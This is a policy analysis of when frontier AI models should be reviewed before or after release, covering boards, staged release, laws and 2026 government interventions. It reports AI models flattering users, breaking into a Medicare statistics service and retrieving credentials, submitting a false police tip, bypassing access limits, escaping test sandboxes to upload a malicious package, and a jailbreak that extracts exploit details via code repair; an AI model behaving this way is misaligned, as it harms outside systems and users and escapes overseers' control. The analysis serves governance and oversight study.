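This is a good example of fast correction, since the episode lasted about five days. It is a weaker argument for launching first, because wide use confirmed a problem that testers had already half noticed. A 45-day wait with the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores, but a few days spent writing a test for flattery might have been enough to catch the problem. The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault, because OpenAI used it to judge the model's readiness by users' approval, which had helped to make the model too agreeable.

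Directors could hardly have reacted in time. A board that met quarterly would, on average, have heard about the update more than a month after OpenAI withdrew it, and OpenAI does not mention any involvement by directors in its account. Staff have to handle an emergency like this one, and directors can ask afterwards why the company overrode its testers and whether its launch rules need to change.

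OpenAI did change them. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. OpenAI said it would now treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model first. The software developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first account of the episode thin, but in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) he compared the second to a good engineering report after an outage.

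OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it. Under a tiered system, managers would probably have put it in the lower tier, where nobody outside management reviews a release beforehand. Review after release is therefore most necessary for updates that seem minor.

### What a rollback cannot undo

OpenAI restored the old model, but it could not take back what the new one had told people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes a model that endorsed harmful statements. Even a low rate of harm adds up at ChatGPT's scale. If half of the 500 million weekly users met the faulty version, and one in 100,000 of those made a serious decision because of it, 2,500 people would have been affected in less than a week. (Nobody has published the real number.)

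Some harm happens too fast for withdrawal to prevent it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a malicious software package that one of Anthropic's models put online. The package was removed quickly, after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems.

A company cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Anyone who has a copy can keep using it, pass it on or train it further to remove its safeguards, and the company usually cannot see what they do with it. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back the GPT-4o update if the model had been open source. A developer of downloadable models can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but the faulty one stays in circulation, so the serious safety review has to happen before release.

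### How long can a fault go unnoticed?

Hundreds of millions of users can notice when a chatbot flatters them, but an agent's break-in to a website may go unnoticed, because the site's owner doesn't know the agent is there and the person who set the task sees only the answer.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. The model had trouble finding the figures and found a way into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

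Documents released to the Australian parliament supply most of the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in order.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible | 83 |
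| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have been told | 92 |

OpenAI failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July had led it to search its records of earlier training and testing, which covered billions of runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. It then sent its warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the company had taken "way too long" and called how it gave notice unacceptable, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The Australian government was responsible for some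 of the remaining delay, since the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

The reported facts also changed during September. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The later statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A board that closed the matter after the first report would have done so too early.

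Anthropic had a similar delay with a less serious case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a false tip on one of them, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them.

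The false tip was one of several incidents Anthropic disclosed that week. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal.

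These incidents happened in training, testing or the companies' internal use, and none involved a customer, so they aren't strictly failures of review after deployment. But they show how slowly a company may detect an agent's actions even when it has all the records. Customers' agents could be harder to check because privacy rules and contracts may limit what the company can read.

They also weaken the case for relying on sign-off before release. A committee that examined only upcoming launches would have missed both models, because OpenAI never intended to release the one that entered the Medicare service, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since the previous year. Longer testing would not have helped by itself either, since the malicious package came from a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told the model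 it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found four incidents of this kind, or about one for every 120 million transcripts it searched.

### A rule for choosing between holding and launching

A simple comparison shows when it is worth holding a release. Holding prevents some expected harm, and it costs customers the benefit of the new model while they wait. It is worthwhile when

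c × p × (h × t + I) > b × d.

On the left, p is the chance that the release has a serious fault, and c is the share of such faults that the company would catch during the hold. A fault that reached users would do harm h each day for the t days until the company reversed it, plus harm I that nobody could reverse. On the right, b is the daily benefit of having the new model instead of the old one, and d is the length of the hold in days. Harm and benefit have to be in the same units.

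Take c = 0.6, p = 0.05, h = 10, t = 4, b = 1 and d = 45, the average wait for a quarterly board. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real model. If all the harm is reversible, so that I = 0, the left side is

0.6 × 0.05 × (10 × 4) = 1.2,

far below the 45 on the right. The company should launch and review later. If the fault could also do irreversible harm of 2,000, the left side becomes

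0.6 × 0.05 × (40 + 2,000) = 61.2,

and the company should hold. The two options are equal at I = 1,460.

Because b is 1 here, the left side is also the longest worthwhile hold, in days. The next table varies the other figures.

| Situation | c | p | t | I | Longest worthwhile hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible fault, fixed within days | 0.6 | 5% | 4 | 0 | 1.2 days |
| The same, but testers have serious doubts | 0.6 | 50% | 4 | 0 | 12 days |
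| Reversible fault that lasts 54 days | 0.6 | 5% | 54 | 0 | 16 days |
| Fault that lasts 450 days and that tests rarely catch | 0.1 | 5% | 450 | 0 | 23 days |
| Irreversible harm | 0.6 | 5% | 4 | 2,000 | 61 days |

The second row resembles the GPT-4o update. Waiting 45 days would have been excessive, but if OpenAI had taken its testers' doubts to mean a 50% chance of a serious fault, delaying the update by up to 12 days would have been worthwhile. An even longer delay would probably have been justified, because b is small for a minor update: customers who wait still have a working model and miss only the improvement.

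Slow detection justifies a longer hold, but not in proportion to the delay. OpenAI took about 15 months to acknowledge that GPT-4o's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. With t = 450 and c = 0.6, the rule would justify a hold of 135 days. But tests would often miss a fault that hundreds of millions of users don't notice, so the fourth row uses a lower c, which reduces the justified hold to 23 days.

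If nobody uses a hold for testing, c is close to zero, so the hold is not worthwhile unless directors notice something in the existing evidence that managers missed or ignored.

When governance is faster, it makes sense to hold more models for review before release. With a quarterly board, irreversible harm has to exceed 1,460 to justify the average wait. With a monthly committee and a 15-day wait, it has to exceed 460. With a weekly committee and a wait of three and a half days, it has to exceed about 77, as long as the company can finish the same tests in that time.

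The rule is much less exact than it looks. If p is 0.5% instead of 5%, the left side in the irreversible case falls from 61.2 to about 6, and the answer reverses. Directors who can't tell which value of p is closer to the truth can't use the formula to decide, but it shows them that p is what they most need to find out. An average also treats a small chance of an enormous disaster the same as a large chance of a modest loss, although many people would give up more to avoid the disaster.

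Managers who choose all the values also have a conflict of interest, because the company receives much of the benefit b while people outside it may bear most of the irreversible harm I. They will be tempted to set I too low, so someone else should set at least that value.

### Staged release as a middle course

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that 5% of customers get the model in the example for ten days, while the other 95% wait. The wait costs 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If any fault shows up in the first group within four days, and harm is proportional to the number of users, expected harm in the irreversible case falls from

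0.05 × 2,040 = 102 to 0.05 × 0.05 × 2,040 = 5.1.

Staging therefore prevents about 97 units of harm with a downside of 9.5, whereas the 45-day hold prevents 61 with a downside of 45. If the harm is fully reversible, staging prevents only 1.9 units and is not worth a ten-day wait.

Both assumptions can fail. A small group may miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, and the company would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance. The company also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI first tried its GPT-4o update on a small scale, in an A/B test, and drew the wrong conclusion from the results.

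Harm is not always proportional to the number of users. One customer with a model that can break into hospital computer systems may do as much damage as a thousand. For such dangers, the company should release the model first to users it trusts, such as security engineers, rather than to a random sample. But security engineers do not represent ordinary users, so a model that could also harm vulnerable people may need a second early group that does.

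OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, from the smallest in February to the largest in November. People could download each version, so OpenAI could hold back the next one but could not recall those already released. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) writes that GPT-2 turned out to be fine and that holding it back felt like "theater". That judgement benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI could not know in February how people would use the model.

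Bau thought much better of how Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its restricted Mythos models. In April 2026 Anthropic found that the model was good enough at hacking to escape from its closed test environment and reach the internet. Anthropic then kept the model from the general public and gave limited access to technology and cybersecurity companies through Project Glasswing. Bau argued that the danger had already appeared in the laboratory and that Anthropic was giving up real money by waiting.

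Each of these stages gave a group of users access to a hosted model, so Anthropic could withdraw access if it had to. The first stage was also meant to let its users find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before other developers had models with similar abilities. Delaying the release for everyone would not have given them that head start. But Anthropic decided who got it, and a small hospital or a local council was unlikely to be among the first.

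Limiting which customers can use a model does not address the risks of testing it before release. Another Mythos model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded the malicious package during pre-deployment testing. A staged release would cover this risk only if its first stage took place inside the company, with a few employees and no live internet access.

A staged release also needs written conditions for moving to the next stage. Without them, the company will widen access because a planned date has arrived or the sales team wants it to. Bau expected investors and national security officials to press for a quick end to the restrictions on Mythos Preview. A company can resist such pressure more easily if it has stated its conditions in advance.

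### What would a board need?

A board that reviews a model after launch can do little if it receives only a summary every few months. It needs monitoring data, agreed conditions for withdrawing the model, and people with the authority to withdraw it at any hour.

For agents, the most useful figure may be the time from a harmful action to its discovery, which was 54 days in the Medicare case. Directors should also ask how many incidents the company's monitors caught at the time and how many they missed and the company found only by searching old records. The report should include near misses too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent internal evaluations that found several configuration errors, which models had used without compromising any outside system.

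Anthropic has also built a real-time monitor. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the decision rule, this brings t close to zero for any attempt the monitor recognises. Directors should find out how thoroughly anyone has tried to defeat such a system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic amended the document to clarify that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring.

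Regular reports are too slow for this purpose. Anthropic publishes its risk reports only every three to six months, though it has begun to publish separate accounts of incidents in between. A safety committee should get the same information within days.

Triggers are easier to agree on before a launch, when no customer depends on the model yet. A company could decide, for example, that it will cut a model's internet access the same day it confirms that the model has broken into an outside system. Anthropic took a similar step after its October findings, when it cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. But it made that decision 12 weeks after the false tip. Another trigger could be a set number of credible reports that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm. A third should cover disclosure,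 with a limit of a few days, rather than the 29 OpenAI took, for telling anyone whose systems a model has entered.

Suspending a model should require less approval than restoring it. The employee on duty should be able to suspend a model immediately, without asking the managers responsible for its revenue. If the cause was serious, restoring the model should require the safety committee's agreement. OpenAI's safety committee receives reports on released models, but its published power is to delay launches. The board would have to state that the committee can also restrict or withdraw a model already in use, including one that only employees use.

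Review after deployment doesn't help if the company has no earlier model to restore. OpenAI could end the GPT-4o episode quickly because the previous version still existed and customers were content with it. A company that retires old models within months should keep the last one ready to run until the new one has been in wide use for some time, and it should rehearse the switch. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore a single model without causing new problems. A board would want to know before an emergency how long its own company's switch would take, especially for a model that thousands of businesses have built into their software.

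## Should governments set the pace of releases?

The decision to release a model stays inside the company whether directors meet before or after the launch. On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra hold, Jackson argued that OpenAI had probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to judge whether each new model is safe enough for the public.

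Some of his reasons concern OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models and waited weeks to tell Australian officials about the Medicare breach. Others apply to every developer. A company makes money by having the best model on sale, and some users reacted to the hold by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thought that companies trying to catch up, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, had huge incentives to ignore safety concerns. People outside the company may also suffer much of the harm from a bad launch.

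The Astra hold is weak evidence for a regulator, though, because OpenAI made the cautious decision without one. A reader replied to Jackson that only the company that made a model can decide not to release it. Requiring government approval would leave companies that power and add a second veto, which matters only when a company wants to launch.

Suppose a company would launch 20% of the dangerous models it builds, and a regulator would miss half of those. The public would then get 10% of the dangerous models instead of 20%. If the company and the regulator each wrongly held back 5% of safe models, the share delayed would rise from 5% to almost 10%. The benefit would be smaller if the regulator relied on the company's own tests, because both would tend to miss the same faults.

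Two weeks before Jackson wrote, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Senate leaders for something similar. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they said they wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before release.

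### What does the law already require?

A law can require a company to publish a document, notify an authority, assess a risk or obtain approval. Only a duty to obtain approval keeps a model off the market when the authority does nothing. The main laws on frontier models in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do not require approval.

| Law | Main duties | Approval before release? |
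|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | No |
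| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notify the European Commission of the most powerful models; assess and reduce serious risks; send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release | No, but the Commission can later require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

Companies sign the EU's voluntary code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code's guideline of 20 business days for evaluators is the closest any of these rules comes to a minimum wait before a launch.

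SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A large developer is one with yearly revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

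The reporting and audit duties in these laws also give nobody outside the company time to stop a release. A developer in California can publish its safety report when it releases the model, so officials and the public may first read it on launch day. An auditor in Illinois who visited once a year would have about twelve Anthropic launches to catch up on. The duties do make it harder for a company to hide a bad process, which may improve its next release.

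### How Washington intervened in 2026

The US government went further than the state laws, mostly without a new statute. In an executive order at the start of June, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies could refuse. At Anthropic's average pace of one launch every 30 days, officials who used the full period would finish assessing each model at about the time the next one was ready.

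Days later, on 12 June, the administration imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173*. Fable had launched three days earlier. Anthropic shut both models down. Export controls limit access to sensitive technology, especially by foreigners, and companies cannot refuse them. A company that serves anonymous customers online may be unable to exclude only the forbidden ones, which would explain why Americans lost access too. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had since given itself the right to check users' identities, and suspected that it was preparing to comply with the controls.

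The administration said its reason was a jailbreak it had learned about from Amazon. Officials complained that Amodei did not take the problem seriously when they called him. He had tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down.

According to Mowshowitz, the jailbreak was a request for Fable to fix some code. Fable would refuse to attack a server, but it would repair the server's software if a user supplied it. Anyone who read the repair could then work out the original weakness and exploit it. In the demonstration, Fable found weaknesses that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could also find easily. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Mowshowitz thought such a fix was impossible, because a model that is good at finding flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers.

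Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, after a 19-day suspension. Mowshowitz opposed the suspension and wrote during its first week, so his account probably gives the weakest version of the government's case. A stronger model may find flaws that older ones miss, and a poor demonstration doesn't prove there was no danger. But suspending one model for something that two others on sale could also do would have prevented little harm. If officials believed Fable could do something worse, they needed to identify it, both to justify the suspension and to tell Anthropic what to fix.

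The voluntary review process took longer to set up. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions that were still open, including how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was really voluntary. The White House finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

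The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. Amodei writes that it promoted steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is not a statute, and it is not known to have delayed any particular model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

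Hashim and colleagues also write that a bill requiring government approval for each advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, American companies already need something close to permission, although no law requires it. The June suspension helps explain why. After seeing the government switch off a competitor's best model on a Friday afternoon, a company has good reason to accept a nominally voluntary review.

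### Would public reviewers be slow, political or badly informed?

The government acted quickly enough in June, suspending the model within three days of its launch, which is faster than a board that waits for its next meeting. It took much longer to let the model back, and the condition for ending the suspension was unclear. An emergency power therefore needs a rule for lifting orders as much as a rule for issuing them. For example, an order could expire after ten days unless officials had published their evidence and a judge had agreed to extend it.

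Political influence is a more serious worry. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at a Commerce Department centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. Informal reporting gives political staff an early look at test results and perhaps a chance to influence which company faces closer examination, though it does not prove that anyone changed a result.

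Anthropic had been in a dispute with the same administration since February over the company's restrictions on military and surveillance uses of Claude. There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the June suspension. But when officials act on a private demonstration and a telephone call, outsiders cannot rule it out, and every company has a reason to stay on good terms with the president. Politics could also make officials too lenient, if they quickly approved a favoured company's model that needed a longer review.

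Governments can employ capable testers, as AISI's work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra showed. Public reviewers also have an advantage over a company's directors because they can compare models from several developers. The June case shows the risk of officials acting without such a comparison, since testing the older models would have put the demonstration in context.

Published criteria and written reasons would help with all three problems. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for any decision to block a model. His company has an obvious interest in such a process, but so does the public, which cannot tell a careful refusal from a political one unless officials give their reasons.

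### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, has revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, so theirs is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

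All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the legislative principles that Amodei published on 30 November. The last column is an inference from how each power works.

| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do | If officials do nothing |
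|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release | The model waits |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards | The release probably goes ahead |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards, and block a model that is unacceptably dangerous | The release probably goes ahead if the model meets the standards |
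| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | Block a release, internal deployment or training | The release probably goes ahead |

MONITOR is the public equivalent of board sign-off. The other proposals are closer to the OpenAI committee's right to delay releases, and they have the same weakness.

Any of these laws would work better with a time limit for review and a rule for what happens when it expires. Hashim and colleagues' comparison lists neither for any of the bills. If an expired deadline counted as approval, reviewers would have to rush, and drug regulators' experience with deadlines suggests that they would make mistakes. If it counted as refusal, an agency with too few staff, or with a grudge, could stop a company without giving a reason. As a compromise, the company could begin a staged release to a small group of vetted users after the deadline while the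 review continued.

The bills also differ in what triggers a review. MONITOR's approval applies to release, while SAFE would have evaluators test a model before internal or external deployment, so they would see it earlier and could examine risks that exist only inside the company. SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as an agent breaking into someone else's website. Liability creates no queue and gives a company a reason to test for longer, but it does little to prevent a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

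SAFE is the only one of the three bills that deals directly with how fast AI improves. It would let regulators require companies to state and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the resources they put into developing them. Regulators could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

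Jacobs presented the plan as a response to models that had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would get that power almost at once, but most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow in that time by a factor of

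2^(18/4) ≈ 23.

By the time they could enforce rules written for today's models, regulators would be applying them to far more capable ones. Even a well-drafted law would involve some delay, because an agency has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can enforce anything. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring companies to accept evaluators immediately and leaving the detailed standards until later.

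FRONTIER has changed the most. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original version on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws. It also scaled a developer's duties to its size. Trahan's revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place, so a company would still have to follow several sets of rules. That is manageable while the states ask mainly for documents, but would be much harder if several began to require approval on different schedules.

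### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's principles are an outline rather than a bill. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei proposes that

1. companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents,
2. government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit frontier models,
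3. every frontier company admits embedded evaluators,
4. a new model waits before it helps to improve later ones, and
5. the government blocks models that reach set capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

Risk assessments at the start of training would reach well beyond release dates, and a safety committee could read them too.

Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He would leave existing liability in place, so a company that failed to take reasonable care could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed the new rules. Mowshowitz agreed strongly with both points. The second is especially relevant to boards, because if official approval protected a company from lawsuits, its directors might stop asking questions once they had it.

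### How would the waiting period work?

The fourth principle covers the use of new models to build their successors, which release rules cannot cover. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could still sell the model during this time, subject to the other rules.

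Suppose that building the next model would take S days with the old model's help and F days with the new one's. If the wait lasts w days and w is less than S, the company completes w/S of the work during the wait and does the rest at the faster speed. The wait therefore delays the next model by

w × (1 − F / S).

If the new model would cut the work from 120 days to 60, a 75-day wait delays it by about 38 days and a 14-day wait delays it by seven. If the new model does not speed up research, there is no delay. The rule therefore causes longer delays as AI takes over more of the work.

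The wait also limits how often the process can repeat. A model cannot help build a successor until its own wait is over, so a 90-day wait could allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. This is why Amodei calls it a speed limit. He wants to prevent a rapid chain of models building models without human understanding, not to stop companies from using AI in research, which they have done for years.

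Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, though employees may still use the new model for safety and security work in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days partly to investors' pressure to release models. This is plausible and helps explain why a company might ask for a law requiring what it will not do voluntarily.

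Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). His estimates are medians from the group's own forecasting model, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
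| 14 days, Anthropic's version | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspected the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continued during the delay. If the forecasting model is even roughly right, a two-week limit on how a company uses its models slows AI more than a six-week pause in one stage of training. Amodei said the pause also helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

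A company could evade the phrase "significantly greater capabilities" by training a slightly better model every month. Each improvement would be too small to trigger the wait, but by the end of the year the company would have a far more capable model. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor. They would also need to check how employees used the model, because an experiment that improves monitoring may also improve the model. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records could do this better than an agency that saw only published reports.

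The waiting period would give directors time for review without delaying customers. A board that met every 60 days could examine each new model before the company began work on a successor. With Anthropic's 14 days, a safety committee would have to meet every two weeks or on demand.

### Too weak or too strict?

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the plan as a whole falls far short. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is too short for the United States to slow down alone. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He also doubts the fifth principle, because officials would have to judge whether safety had kept up with capability, and the science of risk assessment is not ready for that. He would rather cap the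 computing power that companies may use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

Although Lifland thinks poorly of public reviewers, he supports giving the government the power to block models. He expects bitter disputes over individual decisions, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, so the waits would add up to at most 84 days. Häggström is right that this is short if the aim is to solve alignment first, but the 14-day wait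 is more reasonable as a trial of whether a waiting period works in practice.

Opponents consider such rules an unnecessary burden. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the September call for a slowdown, according to Parekh. Obernolte supports some regulation but said it must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, although his administration carried out the year's most forceful intervention.

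Opponents argue in part that foreign developers would benefit, but how much they would benefit depends on the kind of rule. A 30-day review before release, like a wait for directors' approval, would reduce American companies' lead over China only slightly, as long as they kept training. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would reduce the lead more each year, so foreign competition is a much stronger objection to that part of SAFE than to a review of finished models.

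A government could also require foreign companies to pass the same review before selling access to their models in its country. It could not do much about a model whose weights anyone can download. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei would protect the lead by tightening export controls. The White House has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. The hotline would not limit development, but governments would need some such channel before they could agree on a joint limit.

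The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. The White House may still resist. If a law formalised the reviews officials already conduct, the president would lose some discretion, but courts would be more likely to uphold the reviews.

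### Would a common rule move the queue to a public agency?

A common rule would solve much of the competition problem between American companies without an agreement that might break antitrust law. But companies would still compete to finish first. If an agency reviewed models in the order they arrived, a company might submit an unfinished one to secure its place in line.

The agency could also become a worse bottleneck than any board. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made at least 27 launches in the year to December 2026. Suppose that an agency reviews one model at a time, that each review takes the same number of days, and that models arrive at random times. If s is the length of a review and u is the share of the agency's time that reviews take up, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

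wait = u × s / (2 × (1 − u)).

An agency that could handle 30 reviews a year would take about 12 days over each one. With 27 launches it would be busy 90% of the time, and the average model would wait

0.9 × 12.2 / (2 × 0.1) ≈ 55 days

before its review even started. That is longer than the 45-day average wait for a quarterly board. If launches rose above 30 a year, the queue would keep growing. In the autumn, Anthropic alone was launching models at a rate of about 26 a year.

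Either of two fairly small changes would remove most of this delay. If the agency could handle 40 reviews a year, the average wait would be nine to ten days. If it kept a capacity of 30 but reviewed only the more dangerous half of the launches, the wait would fall to about five days. Legislators who want careful reviews without long delays should pay for more reviewers than the average year seems to need, and require approval only for models that cross a stated danger threshold.

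A company would still need its own review of a model if the government also conducted one. Directors can ask about a model at any time, not only when the law requires a review, and can see how it compares with the company's other plans. They can also apply a stricter standard than the law, but they will have little reason to if managers treat government approval as sufficient for release. A board should therefore decide whether it is willing to release a model before learning what the regulator thinks.
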